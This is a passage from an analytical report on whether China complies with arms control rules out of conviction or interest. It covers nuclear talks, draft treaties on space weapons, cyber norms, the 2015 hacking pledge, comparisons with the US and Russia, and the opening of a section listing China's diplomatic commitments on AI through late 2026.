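China stopped issuing annual reports on its civilian plutonium soon after the military reforms in which, by Zhang's account, leaders set the size of the new force. The timing suggests that they wanted to keep the civilian stock available for weapons, or at least to leave other countries unsure about its use. If China wanted the plutonium only for electricity, the reports would have had few drawbacks and would have reassured its neighbors. Electricity may still be the only purpose, and no public evidence shows that China has diverted any of the plutonium.

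### Invitations and refusals, 2020 to 2026

By mid-2020 New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, had about eight months left. The first Trump administration wanted China to join whatever replaced it and invited Beijing to talks with Russia in Vienna that June. China stayed away, and the American delegation published a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags. Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said in July that China would be happy to join "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Washington and Moscow extended New START for five years in 2021 without China.

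China preferred to talk about principles. In January 2022 it helped produce a joint statement in which the five recognized nuclear powers affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also led their work on a glossary of nuclear terms, now in its second edition. These projects gave China a leading role among the nuclear powers without requiring any change in its forces.

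In November 2023 Chinese and American officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control. There was no second round, and in July 2024 China announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This fits the instrumental reading, since China treated the talks as something the United States wanted and could lose. Yet a government can value arms control and still suspend talks to protest about something else. The United States also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

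China's white paper of November 2025 repeated its old demand for "drastic and substantive" cuts by the largest nuclear powers, and said the other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe". In 1982 China asked for the American and Soviet stockpiles to be halved, and the United States and Russia have since cut them by more than 80 percent. But the United States still has about 3,700 warheads, roughly six times as many as China, so Chinese officials can still say the gap is too large.

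New START expired in February 2026, and Zhang points out that this left the largest arsenals without any limits for the first time in half a century. The expiry made China's position easier to defend, since Washington was asking Beijing to accept limits that no longer applied to the United States. It also gave China a reason to want new limits, because the United States and Russia were now free to deploy more warheads.

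On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In that point the leaders repeated the sentence from 2022 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but they set no date and mentioned no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

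The dialogue was still a small change for China. A year earlier, the white paper had condemned those who call for reducing nuclear risks while creating crises as hypocritical. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi asked for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms among the three countries and said that the world should completely prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons "over time". The Arms Control Association noted that he left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

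That omission is weak evidence. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asked China to stop building, China asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. China has not confirmed this. If his account is accurate, China was asking about a cut of slightly more than half of roughly 3,700 weapons, close to what it demanded in 1982. Xi may have chosen not to repeat a demand in front of his guests. China's response to the next large American arms sale to Taiwan will be better evidence of its commitment to the dialogue, because such sales were enough to end the talks in 2024.

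### Why a smaller power may refuse equal limits

Two months before the summit, Tong Zhao wrote that there was "little foreseeable prospect" of an arms control agreement. One difficulty is that limits that look equal can affect small and large arsenals very differently.

A freeze or an equal percentage cut would preserve the six-to-one American lead over China, and the cut would weaken China's ability to retaliate more than a freeze would. If a tenth of China's 620 warheads survived an attack and half of those got past defenses, 31 would reach their targets. After a cut of one fifth, about 25 would, while the United States would still have 2,960 warheads. An equal cap for all three countries, say 1,000 warheads each, would leave China room to grow, but it would not cover missile defenses or conventional weapons, in which the United States is ahead. American leaders would probably dislike this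 cap even more than Chinese leaders would, because Russia and China together would have twice as many warheads as the United States.

Transparency is also riskier for the smaller power. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still be sure of retaliating. China has relied partly on keeping an attacker uncertain about the number and location of its weapons. Meier and Staack quote Fu Cong's argument that, given American missile defenses and new missiles in Asia, nobody could expect China to be open about both its doctrine and its numbers. The government likewise says in the white paper that openness about intentions matters most. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists thought more detail was never likely. However, other governments cannot verify intentions through inspections, and intentions can change faster than silos.

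A purely self-interested government would refuse equal limits for these reasons, but a government that sincerely believed in disarmament might too. Chinese officials could think it unfair for the countries with the largest arsenals to ask a country with a smaller one to stop building. China has argued this since 1980, and many states without nuclear weapons agree that the United States and Russia should lead. The refusal of three-way limits is therefore weak evidence for either reading, although Washington has paid more attention to it than to any other part of China's nuclear diplomacy.

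Steps that a smaller power could more easily take are better evidence. The other four recognized nuclear powers have declared that they no longer produce nuclear material for weapons, and China has not. It says it supports a treaty to end production, but only if the treaty is negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan has blocked the talks for years. Meier and Staack write that many observers suspect China of encouraging Pakistan. A production halt could eventually restrict China's buildup, so its leaders have a military reason to avoid one. They have a much weaker excuse for withholding the civilian plutonium figures, which would not reveal where China's missiles are.

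## China as a maker of rules on cyberspace, outer space and security

In most of its nuclear, chemical and biological diplomacy, China responded to rules that other governments had proposed. On outer space and cyberspace it has drafted its own rules, which makes it what political scientists call a *norm shaper*. Olson criticized Johnston for neglecting how China may have changed others, and *Polarizing the United Nations* (Hulvey 2023) addresses that question. Hulvey writes that Chinese leaders think a great power deserves a larger say in international rules, especially since Beijing had no UN seat when most of today's institutions were founded, and that they also want to reduce American influence over those institutions.

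Both readings can explain why China proposes rules. A state that had come to see institutions as the right place to settle security questions would submit drafts to them, and so would a state that hoped to constrain its rivals. The content of a draft is therefore better evidence of China's motives than the fact that China submitted it. A government that believes in a rule should accept limits on its own weapons and let others verify its compliance.

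### A treaty on weapons in space

On 11 January 2007 China launched a missile from Sichuan province and destroyed one of its own aging weather satellites. The missile was a *direct-ascent* weapon, which is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and releases a device that rams a satellite without first entering orbit. No country had carried out such a test since the United States did in 1985, according to *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space* (Britt 2024). The collision created 3,536 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades, according to *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from the Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit.

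The following year China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space at the Conference on Disarmament. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* criticized the draft for covering only weapons based in space. The draft would not have prohibited China's 2007 test or the United States' use of a ship-launched missile to shoot down one of its own failing satellites in February 2008.

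China and Russia revised their draft treaty on weapons in space in 2014, and the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 10 June 2014* (2014) contains the full text. States that joined would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against each other's satellites. A device counts as "placed in outer space" only if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. China could therefore keep building and deploying direct-ascent missiles. It could also repeat its 2007 test, which destroyed one of its own satellites, because the draft defines force as an action meant to damage another state's satellite. The Space Review pointed out the same gap when the new version appeared.

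The treaty would still require China to keep weapons out of orbit and, in a war, not to fire its missiles at American satellites. The second promise matters because, as Britt notes, China sees the American military's dependence on satellites as a weakness it could exploit. But the draft preserves the right of self-defense and lets a member withdraw on six months' notice. The United States would have to give up more before any war began, since the ban would cover the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome but let China keep its missiles.

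The draft does not provide for inspections and says only that verification "may form the subject of an additional protocol". A member that suspected a violation could ask for an explanation, then for consultations, and then for help from the treaty's executive organization, which could call a meeting to declare a violation. If that failed, the organization could take the dispute to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council, where China and Russia both have vetoes.

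This gap could reflect the difficulty of verification as well as evasion. Britt explains that a satellite built to repair others could also disable them, so its purpose is hard to establish once it is in orbit. A study called PAXSAT A proposed using four satellites to inspect others at close range, but no country or organization has such a system. China's own program includes technology with this kind of dual use. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) examines what was probably a Chinese refueling experiment in orbit during the second half of 2025, and a spacecraft that can dock with a friendly satellite can usually approach a hostile one. Britt suggests inspecting satellites before they enter the most vulnerable orbits, and China and Russia could have proposed something similar in 2014.

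The treaty would take effect only after 20 states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. China would therefore have no obligations under it until the United States, which has led the opposition to the draft, also joined. China obtained similar protection in the test ban treaty through the 44-state rule. Requiring these ratifications is reasonable for a state that doesn't want to disarm alone, but it also lets China promote the draft for years without any risk of having to obey it.

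### The vote against a ban on destructive tests

In April 2022 the United States announced that it would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It then sponsored a UN resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment, which the resolution described as an "urgent, initial measure" to protect the space environment. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). China voted against it, although it was not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022).

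China opposed a ban on these tests, even though many countries could verify it. Britt writes that other countries can tell when such a test happens, how it happened and who carried it out. Nobody can yet verify compliance with the broader treaty that China promoted with Russia.

Chinese officials could defend the vote by arguing, as Beijing did against the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, that the United States was giving up tests it no longer needed while keeping the weapons. The United States had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008. China has also long asked for a binding treaty, and in 2014 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman quoted by the Washington Free Beacon called for one based on the joint draft. But China had destroyed a satellite too, and would have lost about as little as the United States by promising not to do it again.

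In practice, China has followed the rule it voted against. The Secure World Foundation counts more than a dozen Chinese tests of direct-ascent technology since 2005, and only the one in 2007 left long-lived debris. In 2010 and 2013 China aimed its interceptors at ballistic missiles, whose fragments fall back to Earth, and described these as missile defense tests. Missile defense and anti-satellite weapons use nearly the same technology, so outsiders can't be sure which later launches were practice for attacking satellites. In May 2013 China said it had sent a scientific payload more than 10,000 kilometers up, but one analysis of the trajectory put the peak at around 30,000 kilometers, close to the orbits of American early-warning satellites.

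The United States accused China of another anti-satellite test on 23 July 2014, six weeks after China and Russia had submitted their revised treaty. China said it had been testing missile defense. The treaty would have allowed the launch even if the Americans were right. By 2021 American intelligence agencies had concluded that China had fielded missiles able to destroy satellites in low orbits. *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) still describes the tests after 2007 as non-destructive.

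China's restraint is the best evidence in this field that it may have learned from foreign criticism, but its own interests could explain the restraint equally well. The 2007 test produced about half of the 6,904 pieces of debris that trackers have cataloged from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, and that debris threatens Chinese satellites as much as anyone else's. China could also develop its missiles without creating more debris.

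### Codes and norms for cyberspace

China's proposals for cyberspace rest on *cyber sovereignty*, the idea that each government has the right to control the internet within its borders. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a voluntary code of conduct. Under the *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011), states would agree not to use networks for "hostile activities or acts of aggression" or spread "information weapons". The code defines none of these terms and has no means of verification.

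Other clauses are more specific, and they favor the sponsors. States would help curb information that encourages secession or undermines another country's political stability, which China already censored. People would have freedom online only within their national laws. States would also promise not to use their "core technologies" or other advantages to weaken another country's control of its networks, which was mainly a demand on the United States. The code called for governments to manage the internet together, at a time when companies and private organizations, many of them American, played a large part in managing it.

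*An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces much of the code to Russian proposals from 1999. China and Russia developed these proposals with Central Asian governments in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body, before taking them to the UN. China is therefore at most a co-author of this norm. The sponsors, now including Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a new version in the *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (United Nations, 2015). They replaced the reference to national laws with one to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but mainly quoted the passage on when governments may restrict speech. McKune also found that China often cited the code when other countries accused it of hacking, as if proposing rules were evidence of good conduct.

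China also accepted rules that it did not write. Experts appointed by governments, including China's, produced consensus reports on cyberspace in 2013 and 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), written by experts from 20 states, recommends that states not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. It also recommends that they respect UN resolutions on privacy and free expression online, which conflicts with Chinese practice. The experts only "noted" the code of conduct. But they endorsed sovereignty as a basis for security online, and all their norms are "voluntary, non-binding".

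The norm on infrastructure has since been disputed. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denies this. If the accusation is true, China was preparing to break the norm but may not have broken it yet, because the norm covers damage and disruption but not the break-ins that make them possible.

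The UN cybercrime convention, which Russia first proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is a binding treaty that requires its members to criminalize hacking and online fraud and to help each other collect evidence. It does not restrict espionage or cyberattacks by governments, so China could support it without limiting its own intelligence services.

In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to the first meeting of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on these questions. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the position paper calls on countries not to damage each other's critical infrastructure and to prevent a cyber arms race. The position paper also opposes "technological monopolies" and says that no country should have to take sides, both complaints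 China regularly makes about Washington. It also proposes global testing of the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, which could affect Chinese companies too, depending on who did the testing.

Hulvey measured how well China persuades other governments by examining UN votes and transcripts of UN debates on cyberspace, and by running a survey experiment with diplomats. Liberal states moved away from China's position over time, while non-liberal states supported it. The experiment suggested that liberal diplomats objected more to China as the source than to the sovereignty message itself. China can still win votes because liberal states are a minority in the General Assembly.

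### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

A promise China made to the United States is a better test of compliance, because investigators counted intrusions both before and after it. On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Washington said it already did not steal secrets for American companies, so China had to change more to comply. That November China and the other G20 countries endorsed the same rule.

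*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups of hackers that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organizations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

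However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. McClatchy (2018) reported that FireEye's count had fallen below 30 in the months before the agreement, so about three fifths of the fall from April 2014 to May 2016 came before the pledge.

American pressure best fits the timing of the drop in Chinese economic cyber espionage. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and that summer his administration signaled that it was preparing to use them against China. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the sharpest drop came that same summer. FireEye thought China may have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

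Xi's reforms may also have contributed to the decline. His anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using military resources for private gain, which could have included hacking for companies. But he did not place the army's cyber units under a new command until the end of December 2015, after most of the decline had happened. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline partly to embarrassment after his firm publicly identified one of the army's hacking units in 2013. If he was right, the decline resulted from social influence as well as material pressure.

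Some hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye could see only its customers' networks and the break-ins it investigated. It described one group that switched to stealthier tools after researchers exposed its old ones in late 2014. Others changed targets, including one group that apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

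Even a detected intrusion did not prove that China had broken the pledge, because compliance depended on what China did with any stolen data, which no outsider could observe. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor makers. In several cases it did not see the hackers take any data. Some of the files they looked for, such as those on navigation software, could have helped either the army or a Chinese competitor.

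The improvement did not last. In April 2018 FireEye reported a new "surge" of Chinese espionage against law firms, telecommunications companies and cloud computing providers. CrowdStrike, another American security firm, saw Chinese attempts to break into medical research facilities and manufacturers. That December the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had violated the 2015 pledge. China rejected the charges.

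This record favors the instrumental reading. Hacking fell when exposure became more likely and sanctions more credible, and by American accounts it rose again within three years. If Chinese officials had come to think stealing trade secrets was wrong, they would have restrained the Ministry of State Security as well as the army. The episode also shows that China can respond quickly to a specific threat, even in a field where almost nothing can be verified.

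### The Global Security and Global Governance Initiatives

China's most ambitious proposals are also its vaguest. The Global Security Initiative, which Xi announced in April 2022, calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, follow the UN Charter, settle disputes peacefully and take seriously the "legitimate security concerns" of all. Russia had used similar language about its security to justify invading Ukraine that February, so a government could cite the Initiative either against the invasion or in partial defense of it.

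The Global Security Initiative also promotes "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Johnston treated such vocabulary as a sign of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, and Chinese officials now present much of it as China's own contribution. The 1996 border agreement, which Chinese specialists cited as a model in the 1990s, limited military exercises, but the Initiative contains no such limits.

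Xi added the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025, with principles that include sovereign equality, the international rule of law and multilateralism. China's refusal to accept the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea is hard to reconcile with the rule-of-law principle, but the Initiative created no body that could raise such inconsistencies. Neither initiative is a treaty or commits China to numerical limits, deadlines or inspections. Their main value to Beijing is probably status, since other governments' endorsements let it present itself as a leader on security. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the July 2026 position paper a step toward carrying out the Global Governance Initiative.

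### Whom the rules would bind

| Rule and China's position | Effect on China | Effect on its rivals | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on weapons in space (co-author) | No weapons in orbit and no attacks on members' satellites, but it keeps its ground-based missiles | The same duties, which would also end American plans for interceptors in orbit | Hardly; the draft leaves verification for later |
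| Ban on destructive anti-satellite tests (voted against) | No repeat of 2007 | The same | Yes, by tracking launches and debris |
| Code of conduct for cyberspace (co-author) | Little change, and support for its censorship | The United States would give up technological advantages | No |
| UN expert norms (accepted) | No damage to critical infrastructure, on a voluntary basis | The same | Only after an attack, if investigators can identify the attacker |
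| Pledge on commercial hacking (accepted) | An end to theft for Chinese companies | Little change for the United States | Partly; intrusions are sometimes visible, but their purpose is not |
| The two Initiatives (author) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | There is nothing to check |

None of the rules China wrote combines a real sacrifice by China with a way to verify it. The expert norms and the hacking pledge called for larger changes in its behavior, but other countries had a large part in writing both. The instrumental reading predicted this pattern for cyberspace and outer space, but the pattern supports that reading less than it seems to, because most governments draft rules that suit them, and a self-serving draft can be an opening position. For example, China dropped its demand that the test ban treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions once those negotiations became serious.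 Its space treaty has never reached that stage because the United States refused to bargain over the text.

China's years in Geneva shaped how it pursues its proposals more than what it proposes. Its diplomats circulate drafts, revise them after criticism, build coalitions and quote UN documents, none of which Mao's government would have done. They have also learned where these methods work. With a majority in the General Assembly, China can pass a resolution over American objections, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. To get the United States to give up interceptors in orbit, China would have to offer something in return, such as limits on its own missiles.

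## What the cases share, and how other great powers compare

The table below scores the five cases on the six tests. Each entry names the explanation the evidence favors, if only slightly. "Norm or status" means that China showed restraint but that nobody can yet tell whether its leaders acted from conviction or concern for their image.

| Test | Nuclear test ban | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear buildup | Cyberspace and outer space |
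|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of compliance rises | Norm or status | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Instrumental | Cannot tell |
| Nobody can observe | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Instrumental |
| China grows stronger | Norm or status | Norm or status | Cannot tell | Instrumental | Cannot tell |
| Private and public argument | Status | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
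| Domestic law and agencies | Instrumental | Norm | Cannot tell | Does not apply | Instrumental |
| Others break the rule | Norm or status | Instrumental | Instrumental | Does not apply | Cannot tell |

Half of the 30 entries are "cannot tell", including four of the five on unobserved behavior, the test that would best distinguish the two readings. Seven entries favor instrumental compliance, and six favor a norm, status, or one of these without showing which. Two don't apply because no treaty limits the size of China's arsenal. China's restraint on destructive satellite tests since 2007 supports neither reading because China has given up so little by it.

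Only one entry, China's enforcement of chemical rules against its own companies, favors a norm alone, and exporters' interest in a clean record could explain that too. The instrumental entries on cyberspace are also uncertain because they rely largely on accusations by American officials and security companies. Proof that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020 would change the test ban column most. The entry on unobserved behavior would become "instrumental", and the three marked "norm or status" would support status at best.

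The predictions made in advance count more clearly against the norm explanation. If China had internalized these norms, it should have ratified the test ban without waiting for the United States, helped identify who used chemical weapons in Syria, and negotiated limits on its growing nuclear force. It did none of these. The status explanation correctly predicted that China would publicize its chemical inspections and repeat its no-first-use pledge, and the instrumental explanation that it would refuse nuclear caps and draft space rules that don't restrict its own missiles.

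### Depth, verification and power

China's record worsens as commitments get deeper, as Downs and colleagues would expect. It accepted bans on weapons it hardly needed, signed the test ban once its main warhead designs were ready, only partly kept its costly promises on missile exports, and refused any cap on warheads. Chemical weapons inspections are the main exception.

China's record also looks best where verification is strongest, partly because inspections can clear a country of suspicion. Inspectors can settle doubts about declared chemical plants, while doubts about Lop Nur and military toxin research remain unresolved. China may also accept inspectors mainly where it has little to hide. The cases can't show how much of its good behavior the inspections caused.

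As China has grown more powerful, outsiders have not proved that it broke any of the arms treaties it joined when it was weaker. But in these cases it has accepted no new binding limits on its own weapons since 1998, and has preferred voluntary norms and its own drafts. A stronger China may have less reason to accept limits, as Kastner and colleagues would predict. It has also had fewer chances to do so, because the major powers have negotiated few new arms treaties since the 1990s.

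Defenders of the socialization reading have the most trouble explaining how China treats its partners. China had worked inside the chemical weapons organization for two decades when it voted against identifying the attackers in Syria. Defenders must also explain why many Chinese strategists became more skeptical of nuclear arms control after years of contact with foreign specialists.

Realists have the most trouble explaining the test ban, which China accepted despite its weapons scientists' reservations and still defends. They can answer that a good image is also an interest, but then their reading predicts the same behavior as the status explanation.

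### Is the pattern Chinese?

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a far larger scale than anyone has shown China to have done. It helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. In the early 1970s, as it was joining, it set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Moscow acknowledged the program only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Soviet diplomats had been negotiating arms control since the 1950s, but that experience did not restrain the weapons program.

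The United States has more often left treaties openly. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice in December 2001, because it wanted defenses that the treaty prohibited. Unlike secret cheating, a legal exit gives other countries time to react, but it shows the same willingness to drop a limit once it becomes too burdensome.

On nuclear testing, the American record closely resembles China's. The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, yet the United States has not tested since 1992. The US State Department reports that for more than 20 years the heads of the US weapons laboratories have found no current need for explosive tests, so the country has given up fairly little by not testing. In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, according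 to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that great powers can also make deep cuts to their arsenals. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, with inspectors watching. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. For exercises in the Philippines and Japan, the United States has since deployed a launcher that the treaty would have prohibited.

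Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data and refusing Russian inspections. The State Department maintained that the United States still observed the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers. Before the treaty expired in February 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep those limits for another year. Trump declined and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", which his officials said should cover China. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow and Washington were not discussing the matter and that Russia saw no point in new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

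Some failures come from weak capacity rather than calculation. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy its stockpile by 2007, and an extension moved the deadline to April 2012. The United States finished in July 2023, and international inspectors confirmed the destruction. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *The Folly of the State Department’s Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance*, accused the State Department of covering up a plain case of non-compliance. They wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation and wanted the United States to leave the convention. But their complaint is relevant to China, because the State Department makes most of the accusations against Beijing and also certifies U.S. compliance.

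These comparisons exaggerate how often great powers abandon treaties, because they cover well-known failures rather than a representative sample. They also can't show that China is more faithful to its treaties than the United States. China has not withdrawn from any of the four main treaties it joined or signed, but it never belonged to the more demanding nuclear treaties that the United States and Russia left.

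Still, much of China's behavior looks ordinary for a great power. Such powers have cheated where nobody could inspect, left treaties when their interests changed, and cooperated less when a rival stopped cooperating. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a treaty's terms and inspections than from China's membership in it. Nationality still matters in some ways, because China's smaller arsenal makes equal limits riskier for it and its secrecy makes violations harder to detect. China's leaders also face no legislative obstacle comparable to the two-thirds Senate vote an American president needs to ratify a treaty, so China's failure to ratify the test ban is more clearly its leadership's own choice.

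### Johnston's many orders

A government can support one set of international rules while resisting another. In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) describes separate orders in fields such as military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, and finds that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. He therefore rejects the idea of a single American-led order that China either accepts or challenges.

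In his companion article on engagement, Johnston ranks China's support for several sets of international rules. Support is strong for the rules on sovereignty and territorial integrity, which center on the United Nations, moderate for those on trade, and weakest for those on civil and political rights. China often uses one set of rules against another, for example by citing sovereignty when foreigners criticize its human rights record. Johnston also thinks it would be hard to show that China supports the arms control regimes it has joined any less than it did in 1997. The nuclear buildup doesn't contradict this, because China never joined a regime that capped its warheads.

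A simple theory of socialization predicts that China's support will grow in every field where it takes part. Johnston's account predicts lasting differences between fields, depending on what each set of rules requires. China should cooperate most where rules protect governments from interference and least where they let outsiders judge them. This fits its enthusiasm for cyber sovereignty and its objection to the chemical weapons organization assigning blame in Syria. The United States and Russia have expressed similar concerns. In the text of the Shenzhen declaration published by Xinhua, their leaders and China's called state consent "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction.

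The account is less helpful for explaining differences within a single field. Chemical inspections and warhead caps both belong to military affairs, yet China accepts the inspections and refuses the caps. Saying that behavior varies by issue also doesn't explain what causes the variation.

### Domestic stakes, fairness and power

In *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), Foot and Walter compared how closely the two countries' behavior matched international norms on the use of force, exchange rates and other economic policy, nuclear proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. China's consistency with the norms was generally low at first and rose later, though it remained weak on economic policy and climate. The United States had helped create many of the norms but followed them selectively.

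Foot and Walter explain behavior by three things:

- how well an international norm fits the norms that dominate at home;
- whether leaders think the rule and the way governments made it are fair, including who bears the burden;
- what compliance would do to the country's place in the global distribution of power.

Fit with domestic norms matters most when a rule directly and strongly affects daily life or the political system. Otherwise, leaders have more freedom, and fairness and power matter more. Foot and Walter place nuclear non-proliferation among the rules with weaker domestic effects, and most of the arms control cases here probably belong there too.

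This leads to predictions that don't follow from either simple reading. China may accept an intrusive rule if it applies equally to the other great powers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It may also reject a rule that would require it to give up almost nothing if it thinks the rule preserves another country's lead. Its 2022 vote against a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests fits the second prediction. China had little material reason to oppose the ban, and good reason to support it if it wanted general approval.

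Reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012), Daniel Drezner argued that realists could explain much of the same behavior by how well norms match powerful states' interests. Miles Kahler doubted that an outsider could find a clear standard of fairness. He also thought that leaving out human rights made China look better, and that China's secretive politics made it hard to tell whether officials had really accepted a norm. Foot and Walter replied that their theory concerns what leaders perceive as fair. That answers Kahler's point about standards but makes forecasting harder, because China can call any rule it dislikes unfair. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by checking in advance whether a rule gives every great power the same duties and inspections.

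Foot and Walter also found that stronger legal obligations and enforcement made little difference to either country's behavior. This partly conflicts with the model of detection and punishment set out earlier. They did not expect other governments to be able to force a great power to comply, but early detection could still let those governments protect themselves. A country that expects this gains less by cheating.

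Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, consider how much an issue affects the Communist Party's hold on power and how divided Chinese interests are over it. Foreign pressure is likely to backfire on issues the party considers vital to its survival, such as Taiwan. Weiss and Wallace expect slow negotiations and incomplete compliance where interests are divided. On non-proliferation, for example, the national government cooperated while Chinese companies seeking sales undermined its commitments.

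When inspectors find a violation, foreign governments may struggle to tell whether Beijing negotiated in bad faith or could not control the firms involved, as Weiss and Wallace point out. In 2018, for example, investigators traced a rise in CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to Chinese factories. The factories had kept making it despite an international ban because the substitute cost more and was less effective. Beijing's response once it learns of a violation is better evidence of its intentions, especially if it closes profitable factories before anyone threatens sanctions.

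## China's commitments on AI up to late 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI is in force, so China has had none to obey or break. Apart from an agreement to found a new organization, everything China has endorsed on AI safety is a political statement, which a government can abandon without violating international law. Its record on AI is therefore much better evidence of the positions it takes than of how it would behave under a treaty.

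| Item | China's position | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Political declaration |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed with the United States | Statement by two leaders, without verification |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Agreed with the United States | Announced plan to set up a channel |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | Agreed, according to American officials | Oral understandings |
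| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) and Action Plan (2025) | Proposed | Chinese policy documents that bind nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Proposed and signed | Founding agreement with 29 signatories |
| Military AI declarations, 2024 and 2026 | Declined | Non-binding even for countries that joined |
| Call to pace frontier development, September 2026 | Rejected | Essay by a company executive, not a government's offer |

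### Agreements with Washington

In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the declaration of the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The declaration states that many AI risks cross borders and that countries should address them together, but it does not require anyone to stop or disclose anything.

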